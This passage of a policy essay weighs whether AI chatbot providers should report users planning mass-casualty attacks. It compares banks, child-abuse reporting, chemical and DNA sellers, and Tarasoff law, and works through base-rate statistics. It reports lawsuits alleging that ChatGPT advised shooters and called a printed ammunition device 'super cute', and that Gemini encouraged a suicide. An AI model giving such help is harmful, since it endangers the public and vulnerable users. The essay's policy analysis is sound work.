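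Regulators' instructions can also sharply increase the number of reports. Credit card companies in the Netherlands reported 10,771 unusual transactions in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024. According to FIU-the Netherlands, the number rose because the central bank had told the companies to report all fraud, including old cases. If a country required AI companies to report users, a jump in referrals would likewise be weak evidence that more people were planning attacks.

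American regulators have tried to reduce unnecessary suspicious activity reports. Guidance they issued in October 2025 clarified that a transaction just below the cash-reporting limit doesn't automatically call for one, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. Regulators could also raise the minimum dollar amount for filing these reports. GAO cites an estimate that doubling it would have cut the number filed in 2018 by 21%. A chatbot regulator would have no dollar amount to adjust, only a phrase such as "reasonable grounds to suspect", which each company would interpret for itself.

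The time it takes to write a report is one of the few things that still discourage over-reporting. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* warns that banks' use of AI agents could flood the police with reports of uneven quality. AI companies could automate their referrals at least as easily. The article also notes that banks have been filing special reports on marijuana businesses since 2014 and that nobody has published a clear account of whether these helped the police.

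GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use bank reports or whether the reports affected a case, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones were worth sending. OpenAI likewise gave no outcomes when it announced more than 200 referrals. A reporting duty on AI companies would work better if the police also had to record what they found and tell the provider, at least in general terms.

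### Why police can't sort the child abuse reports

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives the child abuse reports that American law requires from online platforms. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. Many begin when software matches a file's digital fingerprint to that of a known abuse image, so the platform can be nearly certain that the file is illegal without guessing what the user intends.

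Police struggle to decide which reports of online child sexual abuse to investigate first. For a 2024 study, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed dozens of people at police forces, platforms and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). They found that two reports could look almost identical even though one led to a person who was abusing a child and the other to someone who had shared an image as a sick joke, because the reports showed only what each person had uploaded. According to estimates in the study, between 5% and 8% of reports lead to an arrest in the United States.

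Platforms make the problem worse when they leave out information. If a company doesn't state that an employee has looked at a file, NCMEC and the police may need a warrant to open it. A Senate inquiry is examining eight companies that sent about 17 million reports, many without details that investigators need, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI*, a brief summary on a news aggregator. A chatbot referral could be as hard to use if it contained only the most frightening message. An officer would also need the messages around it, the model's replies and a plain account of what the provider had checked.

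The total number of reports can also mislead. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun bundling reports about the same viral material, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. The total also depends on whether companies look for abuse material. When European law stopped voluntary scanning for abuse images in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The temporary exemption that later allowed scanning expired in April 2026. An AI company under a similar duty could also reduce its reports by monitoring less.

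OpenAI reports requests for child abuse material as well as uploads of it, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a repost of a news story. A typed request can therefore trigger a report, but many people have an honest reason to ask about nerve agents, while hardly anyone has one to ask for abuse images.

### Selling the ingredients of a bomb

The reporting duty closest to the problem of mass-casualty weapons applies to shops that sell explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can misuse to make homemade explosives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) requires sellers and online marketplaces to report a transaction if, "after taking account of all relevant factors", they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone intends to use the chemical to make explosives illegally. They don't need to know of a target,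 a date or a political cause.

The warning signs listed in the law include a buyer who seems unclear about what the chemical is for or unable to explain it plausibly, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on an unusual way of paying. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) say that one sign doesn't necessarily require a report, though sometimes one is enough. They recommend that trained staff review anything an automated system flags, and that authorities give sellers feedback to help them improve their checks.

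Under the European rule, a seller may refuse a suspicious sale but must report it, even if the customer leaves without buying anything. AI companies usually do the opposite, with models refusing many requests and companies reporting hardly any of them. The European duty covers refused sales because a determined buyer can go to another shop, as the pipe-bomb plotter Charity Lehnert did.

The 24-hour deadline starts when the seller concludes that the transaction is suspicious. A similar deadline for an AI provider would start when a reviewer reached that conclusion, so it wouldn't limit how long a flagged chat could wait for review. British retailers found even this deadline difficult to meet. The British Retail Consortium's *Amendment to the Poisons Act 1972* explained that when a shop raised a concern on a Friday evening, its company often couldn't report it until Monday. Anthropic's report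 about the man who had threatened its chief executive was also delayed over a weekend. It is reasonable to expect a company that anticipates threats at weekends to have someone working then.

Britain's version also covers poisons. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (2024) gives sellers a similar list of signs and adds, "If you're not sure, report it." In England, a seller who fails to report can go to prison for up to three months. The advice is reasonable for a shop that sells a few restricted chemicals and occasionally sees an odd customer. A chatbot company that followed it would report an enormous number of people, because reviewers are unsure about most of what they read.

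It is hard to tell how well the European system works. Reports of suspicious transactions rose under the previous version of the law, according to a European Parliament summary that gives no totals. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that attackers were still obtaining the chemicals, and counted at least 195 deaths in attacks involving homemade explosives between November 2015 and May 2017. The national contact points that received the reports wanted a clearer definition of a suspicious transaction. The death toll doesn't prove that reporting was useless, because nobody knows how many attacks it prevented, and the current law is stricter.

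The FBI began investigating Khalid Aldawsari, a student later convicted of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, after a chemical supplier reported one of his orders in February 2011. A freight company also reported its suspicions. The companies knew only that a private individual had ordered an unusual quantity of a chemical and couldn't explain it well. They hadn't seen his journals or his list of targets.

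The European duty would affect the invented users differently:

- User B, who keeps asking for production instructions, hasn't tried to buy anything, so there is no transaction to report.
- The shops that served User C might have had to report the purchases, but the AI provider has sold nothing and has no duty under this law.
- User E, whose AI agent orders the materials, could create a duty for the provider.

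The law's definition of an online marketplace covers a service that lets sellers and customers make a deal online. An AI company that lets users buy from merchants inside a chat might well meet it. If it did, and User E tried to buy a listed chemical, the company would have 24 hours to report the order if it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. An agent that only fills in forms on a shop's own website fits the definition less easily. The European Union also says that marketplaces have no general duty to monitor users and aren't liable under this law for missing a transaction if their procedures were reasonable.

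User C's case suggests another use for a central contact point. The shop has a record of the purchase but may never learn its purpose, while the AI provider has read what User C wrote but can't confirm the purchase. Each alone might have too little information to justify a police visit. If both reported to the same office, someone there could connect the two reports, although this would mean collecting private information about many people who never become suspects.

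### Checking who is ordering DNA

Most orders that synthetic DNA companies receive for sequences from dangerous viruses and bacteria come from legitimate laboratories, so a dangerous sequence is a reason to find out more about the customer before deciding whether to report anyone. The Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), a draft American policy, proposed that companies check both the customer and the sequence, follow up on any "red flags", and consult government contacts if necessary. If a company still can't establish that the customer and purpose are legitimate, American guidance is to refuse the order and contact the FBI.

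US suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids have never had a general legal duty to report suspicious orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the screening guidance from a voluntary recommendation in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with government life-science grants could buy only from suppliers that met the rules. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, those rules included reporting suspicious orders to the FBI and keeping records.

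A presidential order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a government page, still lists the new version as forthcoming. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former officials called for a law requiring screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

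AI companies could copy the follow-up step. When User B rewords a request for the fifth time, the provider could restrict the account and ask who they are and why they need the information. A vaccine researcher could answer easily. If the user falsely claimed to work at a laboratory, the provider could report that in a referral, which would be more specific than reporting persistence alone. But most DNA customers belong to institutions that can confirm who they are, whereas a novelist or a curious teenager using a chatbot can't produce a letter from a laboratory and shouldn't become a suspect for that reason. Failing the check would justify withholding the answer, but would add very little to the case for calling the police.

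### Who should read the reports first

Banks, platforms and European chemical sellers all report to an office that can review a case before police visit anyone. Police don't visit most of the people behind the 3 million Dutch reports. This makes a low threshold easier to accept than it would be for chatbots, because Anthropic's two known referrals went straight to local police. Van Dort proposes a tip line for serious online threats, with experts who would decide which reports to send to the police. Such an office could learn from all the companies' cases and employ people who can tell whether a question about a toxin makes sense for a chemist. It would also need enough staff at night to avoid delaying urgent reports.

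A report to an office of this kind can still harm the person it names. FinCEN says users and agencies searched its data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. A person could appear in the results for years without knowing that a company had reported them.

Keeping records could provide some of the same benefit with fewer reports. Since investigators mostly look up people they already suspect, a chat that doesn't justify a referral today may still matter if the police later get a warrant for it. European sellers of restricted explosives precursors have to keep certain sales records for 18 months, because someone may make the explosive long after buying the ingredients. A provider could set a similar period for keeping the chats of users it had banned over weapons. This would be less intrusive than sending all those chats to the police, but it would still leave sensitive conversations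 on a company's computers.

### Is a chat more like a library loan?

All these duties start from something fairly definite, such as a payment, an illegal image or an order. A question to a chatbot is usually an attempt to learn something, so a critic could compare it to borrowing a book. In the 1970s and 1980s, the FBI asked staff at scientific libraries to watch for readers who might be Soviet agents. Librarians objected strongly because they feared that people would stop reading about sensitive subjects if they thought somebody was drawing conclusions from what they borrowed. Nearly every American state now has a law protecting library records.

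That objection is convincing for User A and fairly convincing for User B. Both have only asked for information, and a duty to report them would discourage many honest people from asking. Unlike a book, a chatbot can correct a mistake or adapt a method to the equipment someone has, but that is mainly a reason for the model to refuse dangerous help, which doesn't require reporting the user.

The comparison is much weaker for the other users. A library's loan records contain titles and dates, while a chat may contain the user's own account of what they have bought and whom they want to kill. If a borrower told a librarian that they had the ingredients for a poison and meant to use it at a named railway station, few people would expect the librarian to keep that confidential. User C has told the provider about a purchase, User D has stated an intention, and User E has placed an order. All three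 are closer to what a shop assistant or bank clerk would report.

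## Can a provider be sued for staying silent?

A bank that fails to report a suspicious customer risks a fine from its regulator, whereas an AI provider that fails to report a dangerous user is more likely to be sued by the victims. Dozens of people have sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but no court has yet decided whether the company owed them a duty to act.

American law normally imposes no duty to speak up about someone else's plans to harm others. A person who overhears a stranger on a train planning a murder can legally say nothing. The best-known exception arose from a killing in Berkeley, California.

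### The therapist's duty

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but let him go when he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar murdered her, and her parents sued.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled for the victim's parents on the main point of law. It held that a therapist who decides that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person, or who should have decided so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police.

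The therapist had already reported Poddar to the campus police, as AI companies do when they refer a user to law enforcement, but Poddar still killed Tarasoff. The court also held that the police had no duty to warn her. They knew about the threat, but they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, and knowledge alone didn't create a duty.

California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Therapists can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four have neither rule. The permissive rule resembles the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act.

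### Did the duty save lives?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted their rules at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in homicide rates in states that introduced a mandatory duty with changes elsewhere. His model controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. He found that mandatory duties *raised* homicides by about 5%.

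Edwards's explanation is that fewer dangerous people get treatment. Patients with violent thoughts may avoid therapy or hide those thoughts if they know the therapist might report them, and therapists may avoid such patients or avoid asking about violent thoughts.

The result deserves some suspicion. Few killers are in therapy shortly before they kill, so 5% of all homicides is a surprisingly large effect for a rule about therapists. Many states adopted the duty in the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up murder rates in some states much more than in others, and in a model of this kind, the effect of crack can show up as an effect of the duty. The study's data also couldn't show whether any patient had kept quiet.

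It is also unclear how well the finding applies to chatbots. A patient who leaves therapy loses treatment that might have prevented the violence, and nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT has a similar benefit. But a user who expects to be reported can easily switch to a model that runs on their own computer.

### Lior's case for a duty on AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, wants courts to extend the duty to AI companies. She argues mainly that a company may have special knowledge of a threat and be able to act on it. A duty to speak should conflict less with an AI company's other obligations than with a therapist's, because AI companies operate under weaker privacy rules, while therapists must break a strict professional confidence to warn anyone.

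She also thinks a duty to protect would simplify the lawsuits. Plaintiffs who call a chatbot a defective product have to argue about whether software is a product, and then about what went wrong inside a model that nobody fully understands. A negligence claim based on a duty to protect depends more on what the company's staff knew and what they did next.

Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a narrow duty to report. The duty would apply only after an automated system had flagged a user and a human had reviewed the flag, and it could start with the most serious and credible threats. OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 would meet both the flagging and review conditions.

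*Tarasoff* itself weakens her argument from knowledge, because the campus police knew about the threat and still had no duty to warn. A court would have to find a special relationship between the provider and its user. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to find one between a website and a man who died after buying drugs from someone he had met there. The case for a special relationship is somewhat stronger with a chatbot than with a message board, because a chatbot replies in its own words and may talk to the same person every night for months. But a therapist examines and treats the patient, and most AI companies say plainly that their products don't do that.

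The lack of an identifiable victim is another obstacle to suing, especially over mass-casualty weapons. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. The county released him to his mother without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened a large group rather than an identifiable child. User C, who claims to have bought materials, hasn't threatened anyone. User D has named a place, so somebody could at least warn the people there.

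Lior accepts that even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and that reviewers who aren't clinicians would probably raise many false alarms. She also worries that companies might stop monitoring, since they can't have a duty to act on chats they never read. She expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. They may, but her narrow version of the duty still gives companies a reason to try it, because they could avoid the duty by letting software close accounts without human review. The main deterrent is that victims could then sue over the decision to sell an unmonitored product.

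### The Tumbler Ridge cases

In April 2026, families of people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and claiming that a version of ChatGPT was dangerously defective. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families claim that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If OpenAI's own system labelled the activity "planning", the company will have to explain why it later said it had found no "credible and imminent planning". It could fairly answer that a classifier's label doesn't amount to an investigator's finding.

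People who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. They accuse executives of protecting the company's image at the public's expense (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Premier David Eby said OpenAI had caused these suits by walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). British Columbia then sued too, over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

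In its motions to dismiss, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company says that the witnesses and records are there, and that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds that much of the evidence about causation is beyond a California court's power to subpoena. This last point is serious because the plaintiffs will have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the attack, and only Canadian police can say what they would have done with it.

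Moving the litigation to Canada could also greatly reduce the damages OpenAI would pay for staying silent. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering, and British Columbia's wrongful death law mostly compensates relatives for financial losses, so parents recover little for the death of a child.

But Canadian law may help the company less on imminence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man accused of assaulting a sex worker told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill others in one Vancouver neighbourhood. The Supreme Court of Canada let the psychiatrist disclose this, even though the law protects almost nothing more strongly than communications with one's lawyer. The danger had to be clear, serious and imminent, but the victims could be a group. Justice Peter Cory wrote that a sufficiently detailed and chilling threat could count as imminent even if the speaker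 meant to carry it out three years later. The case permits disclosure but doesn't require it, though it still gives a plaintiff in British Columbia a respectable argument that a credible plan seven months away, or a weapon two years away, can be an imminent danger.

In the most recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, as OpenAI and Sam Altman had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the release of the documents on 8 December with narrow redactions, but held back the conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file them under seal. She wrote that one central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems.

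Corley, reportedly the first federal judge to consider the question, also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Other judges needn't follow that finding, which concerned the company's arguments for sealing some documents. But it matters because a provider's best legal excuse for not reporting a user is that the Act forbids it.

### Other suits over warning signs

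Another dispute concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The gunman had allegedly talked at length with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon most effectively. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. The allegation is mainly about help the product gave, and a company can owe a duty not to make a danger worse even if it has no special relationship with the user. Part of the Tumbler Ridge litigation also concerns help ChatGPT allegedly gave. In November Follman reported in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device the Tumbler Ridge shooter made with a 3D printer "super cute" and advised her on improving it.

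In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed on 4 March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his son Jonathan into a romantic delusion and encouraged him to kill himself, which he did in October 2025. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it, even after Jonathan uploaded photographs of knives. Google has replied that Gemini identified itself as an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. The suit combines product liability with negligence. Lior thinks the flags could support a duty to protect him, but automated flags don't show that anyone at Google read his conversations. Under her own narrower proposal, Google might have had no such duty.

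Emily Lyons sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design fed a mentally ill man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause her suit because a similar case was under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he doubted the state case would resolve every claim. He didn't decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

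The suit closest to this subject is about stalking. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, and that a human reviewer then restored it. She says he used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports that described her as dangerous, and sent them to people she knew. She also says OpenAI acknowledged that her complaint about him was very serious but did little. OpenAI reportedly agreed to suspend the account but resisted other requests, including one to tell her if he tried to come back. These details come from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *When a Chatbot Becomes an Accomplice*, a newsletter post that ChatGPT wrote from press reports, so they need checking against the complaint.

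If they are right, the case tests the value of human review. The reviewer may have had a good reason to restore the account, because weapons classifiers also flag novelists and chemists. Under *Tarasoff*, a court would consider whether a competent professional should have seen the danger, but reading chat logs is not a recognised profession and has no agreed standard for judging the reviewer. The court would have to create one, probably from the companies' own written procedures.

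OpenAI and Google may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. It fits these cases poorly because the company's own model wrote the replies, even though the user wrote the prompts, and a claim that the company should have called the police isn't really about publishing.

### Could silence be a crime?

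Someone who aids and abets a crime can be convicted of it. The leading recent decision on what counts as aiding and abetting is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case in which the US Supreme Court drew heavily on criminal law. Relatives of a man killed by Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to remove it. The court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, whereas the companies had treated the group like any other user and mostly stood by.

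On that reasoning, a provider that bans User D and says nothing has plainly not aided an attack. As with material support, the company faces more legal risk if its staff know of a plan and its model keeps helping, because that help is no longer the same service everyone gets. Prosecutors would still have to identify someone at the company who had the necessary intent.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting, but it will be hard to build a case. State law treats anyone who "aids, abets, counsels" a crime as if they had committed it. A jury might consider what ChatGPT told the gunman to be counsel, but ChatGPT can't be a defendant, and nobody has publicly identified an employee who knew what the gunman was planning.

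British Columbia wants to change the law to make such cases easier. In September 2026 Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to create a clearer path to holding people and companies responsible for what an AI does. She argued that a clear line would change the companies' behaviour, but Ottawa hadn't replied by 25 September, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Like Florida's proposed penalties, such a change might do more to make models refuse than to make companies report users.

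### What the threat of a lawsuit does to the threshold

American judges often describe negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. An attack with a mass-casualty weapon would do so much harm that the formula favours reporting even people who are almost certainly harmless.

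As an invented example, suppose an attack would cost the provider $1 billion in damages, a referral costs $5,000 in staff time, and a referral has a one in ten chance of stopping a real attacker. The provider would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attacker. If it also had to count $20,000 of harm to an innocent person from a police visit, it should report only people with more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance.

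In practice, a company faces little legal risk for reporting a user. The Stored Communications Act gives it a defence if it relied in good faith on one of the Act's exceptions, and California generally protects reports to the police from defamation suits unless whoever made the report knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that doubted it would ever lose a suit over staying silent would discount the $1 billion heavily, so the pressure to report is weaker than these figures imply, but it still lowers the threshold for reporting.

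Legal risk also gives providers more reason to report some users than others. A plaintiff's case is strongest when the system flagged the user, a human reviewed the flag, the target was identifiable and the attack followed soon afterwards. User D fits this well, but User C doesn't, because there is no victim to warn and the harm may be years away, by which time a jury would struggle to say what a referral would have changed. A company that set its reporting threshold by its legal risk would therefore report more people who make threats, but not many more who quietly collect materials. Ignoring User B, who has only asked questions, would still carry little legal risk.

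There is little evidence yet of whether the suits have changed how often providers report users, since OpenAI says it loosened its referral criteria before anyone sued and has published no referral count from before the suits. The suits may have had more effect on what employees write down. Some of OpenAI's safety staff reportedly wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, and the families will want a jury to read any message in which staff said so. A company could respond by following such advice more often. It could more easily discourage employees from putting it in writing, which would leave the next reviewer with less information.

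## How many innocent people would be reported?

The threat of a lawsuit gives AI providers a reason to report more people, and most of those extra people would be harmless. Real plotters are so rare that even a very accurate test flags many more harmless people than dangerous ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

### An invented example

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 120 of them, or one in 10 million, are planning an attack with a mass-casualty weapon. Suppose also that a classifier scans every user's conversations, flags 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. All of these numbers except OpenAI's user count are invented.

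Even a classifier this accurate flags about 1.2 million people, of whom 108 are plotters. If the company reported all of them to the police, about one in 11,000 would be a plotter.

Human reviewers therefore read the flagged conversations. Suppose they report 90% of the plotters and 0.1% of the innocent people they see to the police. The police would then receive reports on about 97 plotters and 1,200 innocent people. The positive predictive value, the share of reported people who are plotters, would be about 7.5%.

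Multiplying odds gives the same answer. The odds that a user is a plotter start at one to 10 million. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a plotter as an innocent user (90% divided by 0.1%), and the reviewers are 900 times as likely to refer a flagged plotter as a flagged innocent user. Multiplying the starting odds by 900 twice brings them to about one to 12.

The same method shows how strong a piece of evidence has to be. User B keeps rewording a request for production instructions. If User B was initially no more likely than the average user to be a plotter, persistence would have to be 1,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else just to raise the probability that User B is a plotter to one in 10,000.

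| Change to the example | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97 | 1,200 | 7.5% |
| Only 12 users are plotters | 10 | 1,200 | 0.8% |
| 1,200 users are plotters | 972 | 1,200 | 45% |
| Neither stage ever misses a plotter | 120 | 1,200 | 9% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent users | 97 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent users | 97 | 120 | 45% |

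Catching every plotter hardly changes the positive predictive value, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten changes it enormously.

The example is also optimistic about the reviewers. Reading 1.2 million conversations at five minutes each would take more than 50 people a year, and they would have to make a mistake in only one of every thousand innocent cases. OpenAI actually made more than 200 referrals in three months for violence of every kind, which suggests a much stricter filter than the one in the example.

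### When reviewers repeat the classifier's mistakes

Multiplying by 900 a second time is correct only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. They may not be, because both judge the same text. A realistic first-person story about a poisoner could fool both the classifier and the reviewers for the same reason.

Suppose 1% of the innocent people flagged, or 12,000, have written something that convincing, and reviewers refer half of them. The police would then receive about 7,200 reports on innocent people instead of 1,200, and the positive predictive value would fall from 7.5% to 1.3%.

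*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) lists passages that an AI model and a human annotator both appear to have misread. In one, a chatbot mentioned blowing up "fake worlds for fun", and both the model and an annotator marked this as encouraging violence. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a model and a human make the same mistake.

Software checks have a similar problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests and found that two classifiers of the same kind agreed with each other more closely than either did with a check based on the model's internal activity. Combining the two kinds worked better. A human reviewer would likewise add most by finding information the classifier didn't have, such as whether the user is a published thriller writer.

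### When is a report worth making?

A 7.5% chance that a person is planning mass murder may be quite enough to justify a call to the police. Let B be the benefit of reporting a real plotter, C the cost of reporting an innocent person, and p the probability that the user is a plotter. A report is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

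p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the provider should report only users who are more likely than not to be plotters. If B is nine times C, it should report users whose probability of being plotters is above 10%. This rule resembles Judge Hand's formula for negligence, but B and C here include everyone's gains and losses, not just the provider's.

For a weapon that could kill hundreds of people, B might be 10,000 times C, which puts the bar at about 0.01%. In the invented example, a user flagged by the classifier has a 0.009% chance of being a plotter before human review, just under the bar. The rule therefore comes very close to requiring the company to send the police 1.2 million names without human review.

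B is easy to overstate, which is one reason to resist that conclusion. Most plots fail or do limited harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes its figures from POICN, a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by people outside governments. Of 387 chemical plots in which people apparently intended to release an agent, 214 led to the use of one and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to use. The police may also fail to stop a plotter whom a company reports. Any estimate of B has to account for both possibilities, though better help from AI could make future plots more dangerous than past ones.

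The same database suggests that 120 plotters is too many. It goes back to 1990 and records an average of roughly 15 to 20 of these plots a year worldwide, and not all of those plotters would use one company's chatbot. But it leaves out bomb plots and undiscovered plots. It also leaves out cases in which investigators found only a laptop with information about dangerous pathogens, so someone like User B would not count as a plotter.

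### What happens when the police can't keep up

C also rises with the number of reports. Suppose the police can properly investigate 5,000 cases a year. They could investigate all 1,300 reviewed reports and reach 97 plotters. If they instead received 1.2 million unreviewed reports and chose 5,000 at random, they would probably reach no plotters.

In practice the police would sort the reports first, which is the reviewers' job. Once the police are at full capacity, each extra report may keep them from following up a better one, and C has to include that loss. The provider should then rank its cases and send only the most worrying, however large B is. A legal duty to report could discourage this, as banks' defensive filing suggests. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab makes a similar objection to compulsory reporting, arguing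 that the police already struggle with growing amounts of digital evidence and would have to gather the context that providers lack.

Capacity is a weaker objection when the group is small, like the hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI reported none of them, according to The Decoder. Suppose there were 500 of them and one was a plotter. Reporting them all would be worthwhile if stopping the plotter prevented more harm than the 499 mistaken reports caused. That is more likely if the plotter was close to poisoning a crowd than if they had no realistic way of making anything. Reviewers could reduce the number of mistaken reports by first removing the people who were obviously students or testers.

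Researchers can ask the public how many mistaken reports one prevented attack is worth, though no experiment can settle the question. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) showed people scenarios in which screening wrongly flagged some number of passengers out of 200, and used their choices to estimate how many false alarms they would accept. A similar survey about chatbots would give providers a better guide than their own intuition.

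C also depends on what the provider does. A mistaken refusal does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, so a provider can reasonably refuse on weak evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give more cautious answers when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI doesn't define those signs and says it is still working out how to recognise them reliably.

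### How accurate are real classifiers?

Companies often publish the share of dangerous cases a system catches but not the share of harmless ones it flags. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a catch rate of 94.8% for its biology monitoring on a deliberately difficult set of examples, or 87.7% for users' prompts alone. It gives no false-positive rate with these figures, although that rate matters most in the invented example.

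A single accuracy score can hide the same problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested whether AI models could spot employees who were a threat to an invented company. Two models both scored 0.80 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of threats a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right. One wrongly flagged 2.1% of a baseline group, and the other wrongly flagged 81.3%.

Cunningham and colleagues provide the best figure from real use. They ran their classifier system silently on traffic to Claude for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. That is half the false-alarm rate in the invented example, but the rate is per query, and one person can send hundreds. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 5% of people who sent 100 queries would be flagged at least once. The true share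 is probably lower, because the same people tend to be flagged repeatedly.

Other tests compare harmless and dangerous cases directly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tests a publicly downloadable classifier on seven sets of prompts. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused when asked to screen biological sequences. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside test of an OpenAI model on safe and high-risk biology questions.

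| System | Harmless cases flagged or refused | Dangerous cases flagged or refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (*BioFirewall*) | 37.6% | 82.8% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (*BioFirewall*) | 6.6% | 76.4% | 12 |
| HaloGuard, smaller version | 4.3% | 90.5% | 21 |
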